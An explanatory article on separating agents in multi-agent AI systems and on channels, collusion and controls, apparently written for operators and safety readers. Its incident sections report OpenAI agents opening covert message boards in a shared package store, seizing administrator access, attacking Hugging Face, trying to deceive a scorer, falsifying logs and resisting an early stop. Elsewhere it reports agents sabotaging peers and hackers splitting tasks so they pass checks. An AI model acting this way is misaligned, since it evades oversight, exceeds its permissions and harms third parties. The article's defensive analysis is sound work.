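# Separating AI agents from one another: isolation, hierarchy and unwanted coordination in multi-agent systems

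## What it means to separate AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a task, plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result and plans again, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and stops. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, excludes systems without this loop from its definition of an agent.

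An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its instructions and permissions. Many operators now run several agents at once. If those agents can affect what the others do or know, they form a multi-agent system. This is true even if they are all copies of one design, because each running copy has its own context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next step. Agents in such a system can help, mislead or obstruct one another, or cooperate in ways the operator never approved. Separating agents means limiting their influence on one another.

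A company that sells concert tickets online might maintain its website with three agents: a coder that writes code, a reviewer that reviews it, and a deployer that puts approved code onto the live site.

### Subagents and peers

The company can put an orchestrator in charge, an agent that divides a task and hands out the parts. If a customer complains about a double charge, for example, the orchestrator sends the coder a written brief, waits for the corrected code, passes it to the reviewer, and calls the deployer once the reviewer approves it. The coder, reviewer and deployer are then subagents. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI developer Anthropic, a subagent has its own context, instructions, tools and permissions. Anthropic recommends using one for side tasks because it returns only a summary of its work. Anthropic's research product also has a lead agent, which delegates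 to specialised subagents working in parallel. However, Anthropic considers this design a poor fit for work in which the agents depend heavily on one another.

An orchestrator calls a subagent much as it calls any other tool, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents already work together efficiently in this way, but they have trouble when the other agents are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear ranking among them.

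The agents in the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, are such peers. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the organisers gave a handful of agents a shared goal, gave each one memory files and a virtual computer, and let them communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. If the ticket company worked this way, its three agents would run for months, each would build up its own notes on the website, and none would have to take orders from another.

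The distinction is less clear in real products. Claude Code also offers "agent teams", an experimental feature in which agents message each other directly and pick tasks from a shared list. When the feature is on, a subagent that Claude gives a name starts as a teammate. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that a team can therefore form without the user asking for one.

An operator can also end up with a group of agents without meaning to build one. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in the first half of 2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents, with coding tools the main exception. But agents that worked for different people in one organisation could still encounter each other through documents, calendars and code.

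### The channels between agents

A channel is any route by which one agent's output can reach another. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of how such agents communicate, distinguish messages sent from agent to agent from a "blackboard", a common store to which agents post and from which they read. An operator who wants to separate agents needs a somewhat finer list:

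- **Direct messages.** The reviewer writes to the coder that the refund function fails on an empty basket.
- **Shared memory.** All three agents keep their notes in one file. The coder records that the payment tests are unreliable, and weeks later the reviewer reads the note and disregards a test failure that was real.
- **Shared files and services.** The agents use the same repository (the store that holds the program's code and its history), the same error log and the same test server. Whatever the coder leaves there, the others can come across.
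- **One agent's output as another's input.** The reviewer reads the coder's work, and the deployer reads the reviewer's verdict. Nobody would call this a conversation. Yet a comment inside the code enters the reviewer's context as text, just as a message would.

The last channel is the hardest to do without, because the agents do their work through it. It can also spread mistakes. Yan and colleagues note that when agents act in sequence and each builds on what came before, an early error carries through every later step.

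The categories overlap in practice. In Claude Code's agent teams, an agent sends a message by writing to the recipient's mailbox, which is a file on the user's disk. An operator who switches off a messaging tool but leaves the agents a shared disk may therefore do little to stop them from communicating. Agents can also communicate through things that nobody built for that purpose. Anderson (2026) recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI's agents made a message board out of filenames during their 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

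### Isolation, containment, monitoring and hierarchy

Isolation removes or restricts the channels between agents. The ticket company isolates its reviewer by giving it only the finished code, with no chat with the coder and no shared notes. Isolation is a matter of degree, since the reviewer still needs access to the code.

Containment restricts what agents can reach in the outside world. Suppose that the company runs all three agents on a server without internet access and lets them exchange messages freely. They are contained and not isolated. Now suppose that it cuts every internal link between coder and reviewer but gives both the open web. They are uncontained, and their isolation lasts only until both write to the same public website. The internet is itself a very large shared service, so weak containment can undo isolation. (How operators build these barriers, from separate memories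 to separate machines, is a technical matter of its own.)

Monitoring means leaving the channels between agents open and checking the messages sent through them. In one of Claude Code's modes, an automatic classifier reviews each message between agents before delivery and can block it. The classifier also treats an approval that one agent relays to another as untrusted, because only the human user can give consent. A monitor that can block messages comes close to selective isolation, but it has to recognise a harmful message to stop it, whereas a closed channel stops every message, harmful or not.

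Hierarchy also leaves the channels open, but it gives some agents authority to assign, review or overrule the work of others. The reviewer can reject the coder's work, and the coder cannot overturn that decision. How much authority a senior agent has depends on the details of the system. A team lead in Claude Code keeps its position for the whole session and cannot hand it over. But when a teammate submits a plan for approval, the software approves it in the lead's session without the lead reviewing it, and a teammate may refuse the lead's request to shut down. The permission prompts that go to the human user are a stronger check.

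### Two agents and one repository

The ticket company now adds a second coder. The two coders exchange no messages, share no notes, and have no information that the other exists, but both edit the same repository. Has the company separated them?

Two coding agents that share a repository are not isolated from each other. When the first renames a function, the second finds its own code broken and changes its approach, so the first agent's output has affected the second. The agents may still be fully contained if the repository is on a closed server. There is no hierarchy between them unless one can reject the other's changes. Whether monitoring works depends on which system the company checks. The repository keeps a history of every edit, but a monitor on the message system would record none of them.

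An experiment by Anthropic comes close to this case. The researchers started three copies of one Claude model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first, but they soon ran into each other's work. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents apologized and arranged a truce in text files and in commit messages, the short notes that accompany a change to a repository.

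Operators can narrow this channel. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends worktrees, which give each agent its own working copy of the repository so that parallel agents never edit the same files. The channel reopens when the company merges the copies, because each coder then builds on what the other has written. Claude Code does not put the members of an agent team in separate worktrees, and its manual warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other. It advises giving each teammate its own set of files.

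The useful test is therefore whether anything one agent does can change what another reads or can do, which is much broader than whether the two can exchange messages.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Separation matters to an operator because groups of agents can fail in ways that depend on how the agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into three kinds, according to whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. The names of the three kinds sound human, but Reid and colleagues caution that a word such as "colluding" describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and implies nothing about human-like intent.

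Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned American rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they move left. When both were put on the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The set-up nearly guaranteed a clash, so the figures don't estimate how often agents miscoordinate in practice, but they do show that two sound strategies can be incompatible.

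Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. By this definition, an AI assistant can cause conflict without open hostility, for example by booking a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The conflict was more severe among Anthropic's three copies with their three programming languages, which disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that found and stopped the others' processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

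Collusion is cooperation that only the participants want, usually at a third party's expense. In 2017, German petrol stations began to widely adopt software that adjusted prices using, among other things, information about competitors. In markets with two competitors, margins rose by 28%, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite. They take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to collude, though we cannot tell from margins alone how the programs arrived at their prices. Hammond and colleagues also point out that two agents' actions can match because they have a common cause, so similar behaviour does not prove that the agents were in contact.

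The same failure can result from miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Suppose faulty code reaches the ticket company's live site. In a case of miscoordination, the coder and the reviewer may each have left the testing to the other. In a case of conflict, the coder may have had instructions to be fast and the reviewer to be thorough, and the coder found a way around the review. In a case of collusion, both agents may score points for every finished task, so the reviewer approves everything. Better communication should fix miscoordination, because agents with identical goals gain nothing by misleading each other, but it could make collusion worse. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may do more damage.

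### What tests of single agents miss

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Each of the two driving models would pass such a test because it follows the rules it learned, and the failure occurs only when the two models interact.

Anthropic measured a gap of this sort. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among individual members. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most of the models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while groups of Mythos 5, the best performer, did so in about 85%. The models could solve the problem, but the groups lacked a reliable way to bring out the decisive facts and act on them. Testing one agent with all the facts would not have revealed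 this weakness.

Safety checks have the same weakness. Anderson argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each member is safe, and cites a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave these to other Claude agents, and each piece passed the checks because the pieces were harmful only in combination.

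Single-agent tests are still useful. Many group failures start with the failure of one agent, which others then spread or amplify, and Reid and colleagues treat the safety of the individual agent as the foundation for everything else. But they object to testing only individual agents, because some failures cannot be traced to any one agent. Testing only individual agents was still common practice in August 2026. Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in the system cards that developers publish with their models: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents.

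## Why operators separate agents, and how it is done

A group of agents can fail even when each agent passes its own tests, so an operator has to decide not only which agents to use, but also what each can access and which others it can influence. Operators separate agents for six main reasons, and a barrier that helps with one may not help with another.

### The reasons for separation

An attacker can hijack an agent without breaking into any computer, by hiding an instruction in a web page or error message that the agent reads. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it reads as text in the same context, so the hidden instruction can override the operator's. Operators cannot count on preventing this, so they try to limit what a hijacked agent can reach, its "blast radius". Other agents fall within that radius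 if they trust what the hijacked one sends them. At the ticket company, a hijacked coder has no access to the live site, but it can falsely tell the deployer that the reviewer has approved the code. A deployer that acts on this message is a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of an agent that has none. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures begin when agents treat each other's messages as trusted reasoning by default.

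Separation also protects credentials and confidential data. A model can repeat anything in its context, and telling it not to does not reliably prevent this. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models summarising meetings leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a 2026 paper that Reid and colleagues also cite found that models get worse at withholding information as a conversation grows longer. An agent cannot leak a secret it never receives, so the operator can give each task and each customer a separate context. The operator can also have the agent work with placeholders such as CUSTOMER_ID, which ordinary software replaces with the real value after checking that the recipient may see it.

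An agent's context can become unreliable without any attacker. In long conversations agents lose track of their task, and details from one job can slip into the next. If agents share storage, a mistake can remain there after the task that produced it has ended. In the AI Village in mid-2025, according to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. Separate storage would have kept the file from the other agents, but it would not have stopped o3's original request.

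A reviewer is useful only if its judgement does not depend on the author's. If the ticket company's reviewer reads the coder's explanation before the code, it may adopt the coder's mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding agents' answers from one another until each has given its own, because language models tend to move towards the majority view. Separation does not, however, remove the errors that copies of one model share. Test runs need to be separated for the same reason. Operators repeat a test because an agent may behave differently each time, but ten runs count as ten observations only if no run can read what another left behind. An agent that finds an earlier run's solution on a shared disk may pass without being able to solve the problem.

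Isolation can also prevent coordination that the operator never approved, because agents that cannot exchange messages cannot use them to agree on a plan. They can still adapt to each other's visible actions, such as prices or bids, and agents that are allowed some messages can hide signals in them. Reid and colleagues propose a layer that rewords each message before delivery, which blocks many hidden signals but not all.

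The last reason to separate agents is to tell which one did what. If three agents use one account, the log records that the account issued a refund, but not which agent asked for it. Reid and colleagues want every running copy of an agent to have its own identity, even when the copies are otherwise identical, and a named person responsible for it. Separate identities help when the records are incomplete. They are less useful when the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to find, and they cannot settle cases where harm arose from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Isolation can even make an investigation harder, because each agent's log covers only part of what happened and the operator has to piece the logs together.

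### Red Hat's example

In July 2026 the software company Red Hat published a tutorial, *Build a multi-agent supervisor pattern on Red Hat AI*, that applies several of these reasons to one case. An online shop's checkout fails, and an AI agent investigates. It needs access to three systems: one with metrics such as response times and error rates, one with the application's logs, and one with internal documents, including reports on past incidents. The logs contain data that customers sent to the shop, so an attacker can send text that ends up in a log entry and contains an instruction for whatever agent reads it.

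| Arrangement | What the planted instruction can reach |
|---|---|
| One agent with access to all three systems | Logs, metrics and internal documents, with the credentials for each, and the system that releases new software |
| Three specialised agents in one container | Much the same, because the agents share memory and network access |
| Three specialised agents, each in its own sandbox | The logs and a model server; the orchestrator, through the log agent's summary |

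The middle row is easy to overlook. Companies already split such work among specialised agents because it is faster. Red Hat reports that the payments firm Razorpay cut its investigations from 20–40 minutes to 90 seconds this way. But specialisation alone does not create a security barrier. If the agents run in one container, a single network policy has to allow everything any of them needs, and credentials can remain there after the agent that used them has finished.

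In Red Hat's solution, Claude runs in Anthropic's cloud as the orchestrator and hands out three tasks. For each task, a script on the shop's own servers creates a sandbox, a closed environment for running a program. The script installs the software the agent needs, opens the permitted network connections, runs the agent, collects its summary and deletes the sandbox. The log agent can contact the log store and a server that runs its language model. If a planted instruction hijacks the agent, the attacker can search the logs, including any customer data in them, but cannot query the metrics or open the internal documents.

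Claude, the orchestrator, never sees the raw logs, but it still needs the log agent's summary and bases its conclusions on it. In Red Hat's demonstration, Claude combined the three agents' summaries and recommended going back to the previous version of the software. A hijacked log agent could cause the wrong repair by supplying a false error report. It could also put customer data into the summary, or word the summary so that Claude sends a harmful task to one of the other two agents. Claude assigns tasks through a general command-line tool, so the limits on that tool matter as much as the limits on the three agents.

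Operators who copy the design should also check its network rules. Every sandbox starts with access to a public software package site. Red Hat says the next step narrows the agent's access, but the commands it gives only add permitted addresses.

Red Hat ran the whole process on real servers with simulated data and confirmed that a sandbox refused a connection to the model server until the policy allowed it. It does not report trying to plant an instruction in the logs, so the smaller blast radius is inferred from the design. The sandboxes take time to set up, and Red Hat advises using just one if the agent needs only one system.

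### The layers of separation

The sandboxes in this example run on NVIDIA's OpenShell. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026) describes how OpenShell separates agents that share a machine. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation* gives broader guidance for financial firms. Both documents describe practices without reporting test results.

**Process.** Each agent runs in its own container, which gives it a separate view of the machine. For critical agents, FINOS recommends virtual machines, which each have their own operating system. OpenShell also runs agents without administrator rights and filters their requests to the operating system. These measures stop one agent from reading another's working memory or shutting it down, as Anthropic's three copies of Claude did to each other. Agents can still reach any files or services they share.

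**File system.** The operator lists the folders that each agent may read and write. In OpenShell, two agents can use the same folder only if both of their policies list it. Keeping folders separate stops agents from communicating through a shared disk, including through mailbox files like those in Claude Code's agent teams. It does not stop them from communicating through a repository on another server, because they reach that over the network.

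**Network.** OpenShell blocks all connections by default, so agents cannot contact each other directly. Red Hat's rules also specify which program in the sandbox may use a connection. But two agents can still communicate through any permitted address they share, such as the ticket company's error log.

**Credentials.** Separate keys limit what an agent can do at an address it is allowed to contact. If the reviewer's key to the repository permits only reading, the reviewer cannot leave anything there for the coder. OpenShell supplies keys to each sandbox separately and removes them when the operator deletes the sandbox. FINOS rules out shared credentials and wants every request to carry the identity of the agent that made it. However, an agent without a key can still ask an agent that has one to act for it. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues propose checking permission again at every sensitive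 action and giving a subagent only a narrow part of its orchestrator's authority.

**Memory.** FINOS recommends keeping what agents store between tasks in separate databases with separate encryption keys. The ticket company's reviewer would then never see the coder's notes, but it would still read the comments in the code.

**Message access.** FINOS recommends a table of which types of agent may communicate, along with identity checks, encryption, filters and logs. An identity check stops an outsider from posing as a reviewer agent, but a hijacked reviewer will still pass it. Reid and colleagues also want agents to fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a chatbot uses free text to ask a booking agent for a trip to Sydney, and the booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket for a flight from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has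 to use a form, the booking agent finds the airport field empty and asks. Fixed fields also help with security, since a field that accepts only dates can't hold a hidden instruction, although a comment field still can.

FINOS acknowledges that these measures add maintenance work, can slow the agents down and have to be balanced against the need for agents to collaborate. For large systems, it suggests using additional agents to monitor the others and review the logs. These agents read text from across the system, so a planted instruction could reach them too.

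### Agents from different organisations

These layers work best when one operator controls every agent. Reid and colleagues built their framework around what changes when no single operator does. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

The simplest tier is singular governance, in which one organisation runs all the agents. The organisation can impose every kind of separation described above and log the whole chain of actions. It can also set up shutdown so that stopping an orchestrator stops its subagents, which might otherwise keep running unnoticed. An organisation can leave this tier by accident. If a customer sends a shopping agent to the ticket company's help chat, the company's agents are dealing with an agent that the company does not govern.

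Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. Suppose the ticket company's agent buys seats from concert venues' agents on a common marketplace. The company can confine its own agent, keep a separate context for each venue and require human approval for large purchases. It cannot inspect or isolate a venue's agent, or take back data that its own agent has sent.

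Other controls therefore have to come from the agreement between the organisations or from the marketplace. The agreement can require joint tests and incident reports, and define words such as "authorise" so that both sides mean the same thing. The marketplace can limit agents to monitored channels and a fixed message format. It can label data with its origin, which helps investigators trace a malicious instruction to its source. It can also keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and delay transactions so that people have time to cancel them.

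A shared marketplace still cannot control an agent that leaves it. One agent there might send another a link and propose continuing the conversation elsewhere, beyond the marketplace's monitoring. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape". Their main control against it relies on the agent's operator, who can restrict the agent to an approved list of services and have it treat links from others as information, not instructions.

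In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no common rules. An operator there can separate its own agent from other agents, but it cannot keep those agents apart from each other. Reid and colleagues describe two opposite approaches. The operator can keep its agent narrow, with few tools and fixed procedures, and test it against hostile agents. Or it can give the agent broad freedom and rely on voluntary standards. For example, tool makers could sign their releases, and a registry could tie each agent to a verified person or organisation so that one party cannot pose as many. They advise operators taking either approach to assume that any other agent may be hostile, since a dishonest agent can easily fake good behaviour.

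Much of this depends on things that do not exist yet. Reid and colleagues say that even a single organisation lacks good methods for testing a whole system of agents, because the number of possible situations grows quickly and the same starting point can lead to different results. Companies also rarely share data on failures. When several organisations are involved, suppliers may use incompatible standards, and joint testing needs shared environments that researchers are still developing. The gaps are largest in open environments, where no widely trusted body issues identities for agents, there is no reliable way to announce that an identity is no longer valid, and no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms.

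### Evidence that separation reduces harm

Reid and colleagues offer their controls as options that could in principle help, and leave the choice to the operator. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) adds experimental evidence on hijacked agents. The team built a system in which a researcher agent gathers information, a validator approves or rejects an action, and an executor carries it out on a database of emails. A supervisor passes the work along in a fixed order. The team then replaced the validator with a compromised program that forged approvals. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action, in all 72 trials.

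The team next added two checks outside the language models. The executor acted only if it received a signed permit for that task and a separate policy allowed the action. No unsafe action got through, although the validator was as compromised as before. All the agents still used one shared record, so the protection came from separating their authority rather than closing a channel between them. A valid signature proves where a permit came from but not that the action is acceptable, and the signed permit made no difference when the attacker had the signing key, while the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action.

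The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. Safin and colleagues simulated the compromise, used one language model and 60 tasks, and at first based the policy on the same labels they used to score the results. A handwritten policy that did not use the labels worked equally well, but the same team wrote it. A company would have to write such a policy without knowing which actions its agents will attempt.

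The team also tried a more realistic attack, a forged approval inside a document that the researcher retrieved. The validator let no unsafe action through, even without the extra checks, so this test gives little evidence of their value. With the checks on, however, the validator rejected 49% of legitimate tasks. A filter that removed the forged claims beforehand cut that rate to 7%, but the validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, which the executor's checks still blocked.

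*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested four existing agent systems and found at least one serious vulnerability in each. Where a system did not separate the processes of different users, the researchers could easily extract other users' entire sessions. They conclude that sandboxing can block the related attacks if developers implement it correctly. These attacks crossed between users rather than between agents in a team, but process isolation is the same barrier in both cases.

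For the other reasons to separate agents, there is clearer evidence of the problem than of the remedy. The leaks from meeting summaries and the AI Village's imaginary contact list show what can go wrong when agents share a context or a disk, but neither case includes a comparison with isolated agents. Jing and colleagues say only that dividing memory and privileges "may be more durable" than filtering prompts. The advice to give each agent its own identity and log is based on ordinary security practice, without measurements of how much it helps. The case for using isolation to prevent coordination is weaker still, because it assumes the operator knows every channel between agents, and agents have already found some that operators had overlooked.

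## How agents meant to be separate came into contact

The channels that operators overlook are usually indirect, like the repository that the ticket company's two coders shared. One agent changes something in its surroundings and another comes across the change later, so the two need not run at the same time. Biologists call this stigmergy, and ants coordinate this way through scent trails.

Suppose the ticket company closes every direct link between its coder and its reviewer, but both still install software through one internal package store. The store keeps a copy of every package it fetches to speed up later requests. If the coder requests a package, a reviewer that lists the store's contents can see that the store has another user. The company never gave either agent permission to send messages, but the coder can write to the store by requesting packages, and the reviewer can read what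 the coder leaves there.

In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes how such traces turned into conversations while it was training some of its models. An agent would leave a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself or to test what the system allowed. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and use the same place to contact them.

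### What OpenAI kept apart

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether an agent can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, without direct internet access, and intended each to work alone. But the agents got the ordinary software packages they needed from Artifactory, a package store that many of OpenAI's research containers shared. Until early July, those containers also shared a login to it.

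OpenAI designed these controls mainly for containment. The risks it lists for them are uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor records of what a model did on the network. It does not list contact between agents. Artifactory also does not separate its users' activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, point out that an agent could notice what others were downloading even before any of them tried to communicate. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety research group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents wrote and did.

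### The first message board and the second

Contact began two months before the attack, in a task unrelated to hacking. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. To do this, the agents needed only the login that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages.

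The break-ins came later. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. Agents used it so heavily that it failed on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. The company removed the shared login from new work and blocked the routes agents had used to gain administrator rights. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory without the old messages.

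OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July with at least tens of thousands of agents. By the afternoon of 8 July, some of them had found a new way to leave notes in the same service. That evening another agent, which had not seen those notes, started a separate board after judging its task impossible. It asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, and this became the main board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

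The clean-up had removed the messages, but the agents still shared a service in which they could leave traces, and the models were still inclined to do so. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which according to OpenAI had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training its models to collaborate through an official tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

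Traces can also outlast the agents that leave them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used both to regain administrator access.

### What the agents exchanged

Most of the raw traffic on the board was files, which agents cut into thousands of pieces because each entry had a length limit. Among the non-file messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about 37,000 shared information or ideas and about 19,000 were questions or requests. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams. Many other agents had different tasks but shared the difficulty that the flaw they were supposed to use could not produce the flag.

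Within hours the agents had learned to generate flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They passed this belief on to newcomers. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. A mistaken belief became more credible to the agents as they relayed it on the board, much as it had with the empty contact list in the AI Village.

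The group also developed a rough organisation that no operator had set up. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and nine had received work that led back to it. Agents posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from overwriting their work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. These conventions did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, took their silence as consent and went ahead.

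Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. On 9 July one agent agreed to try an action that could crash it permanently, announced the attempt on the board and never reported back. Other agents then warned against repeating the test. Some agents left small programs running so that, after the agents had finished, the programs would report to the board on how the scoring worked. These reports could help only other agents, because the agent that left the program would no longer be there to read them. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents used the board to reach several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that the agents never found a general way past the scorer, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them from finding one.

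The attack on Hugging Face began as part of this search. The agents hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them. The next morning the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, another agent confirmed the method on the board, and hundreds left their other projects to join. They then ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

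### What their reasoning contained about other agents

Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act. This text does not always show what caused an action, but it does show what the model considered. When agents came across the board, their reasoning often included lines such as "We’ve found other agents!" Many called the others "peers" or a "collective" and posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. One agent, asked to end its run early for an experiment, first objected that it would lose its chance of success. After others pressed it, it reasoned that the chance was close to zero anyway and agreed.

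Agents also cited each other's conduct as a reason to carry on. One noted that the attack went beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but few changed their behavior because of it.

In their recorded reasoning, however, agents seldom gave concern for other agents as their main reason. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and helping peers in 21. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. A solution helps only agents with the same task, but a way past the scorer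 would have helped every agent on the board, which gave agents with unrelated tasks a reason to cooperate.

Agents occasionally used the board to hold one another back. One agent that wanted to email a researcher for access to a private dataset first asked for consent on the board. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. At least one agent refused to join the attack. But none of them alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

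These findings about reasoning are less certain than the message counts. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, though only in what looked like small tests. The evidence for who wrote each message is stronger, because the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that posted them.

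### Contact across test runs

OpenAI's agents mostly met in a service inside the company. Agents can also meet in similar places on the internet, which are harder for an operator to clear. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran agents on two hacking challenges. Of the 122 runs, 43 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action across 10 runs. In one case, the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

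The institute also found contact between runs. Anderson reports that instances of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Using a new container for each run does not prevent this, because the repositories and accounts are outside the container and remain after the run ends. Runs linked this way no longer count as separate observations.

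Anderson doesn't say how many runs involved coordination, so the finding shows only that it can happen. He considers the case less serious than OpenAI's, but it involved another developer's model and another organisation's test, which makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to a quirk of OpenAI's research model.

### Did contact make the agents behave worse?

Anderson suggests that the group in the OpenAI incident may have made its members behave worse, or that agents already breaking the rules may have gathered on the board.

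There is good evidence that such agents did gather on the board. Most found it while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents also joined more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and far from a random sample.

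Agents also broke rules when they were alone. On 8 May, before the first board existed, an agent with a blocked spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. Another agent in training had to set a social media post to a particular time, found no button for it, and took control of its machine to change the time directly. On this evidence, isolation alone would not have made the agents in the July tests well behaved.

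The agents' behaviour also changed once they were on the board, which a biased selection of agents does not explain. Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% were taking part in the attack when one agent showed that data could be extracted from Hugging Face. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%, although some may have taken part only briefly. These agents had already been cheating, and contact gave them a common target and the means to reach it.

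It is harder to tell whether contact also weakened their restraint. The remark about peers points that way, and OpenAI counts messages between agents among the causes of the incident, together with impossible tasks and unusually persistent models. Yet an agent that finds a working method by itself might use it just as readily. Anderson suggests that the agents may have been easy to influence because the group's example justified what they were already doing. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same impossible tasks to agents with and without a board, and offer both groups the same method. (How behaviour passes from one agent to another is a wider subject, with experiments of its own.)

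For now, the agents' earlier conduct best explains which of them found the board, and their contact with one another best explains the size and direction of what followed. An operator can therefore remove broken tasks so that fewer agents look for a way out, and remove shared writable services to limit what agents can do together.

### Missed warnings and later changes

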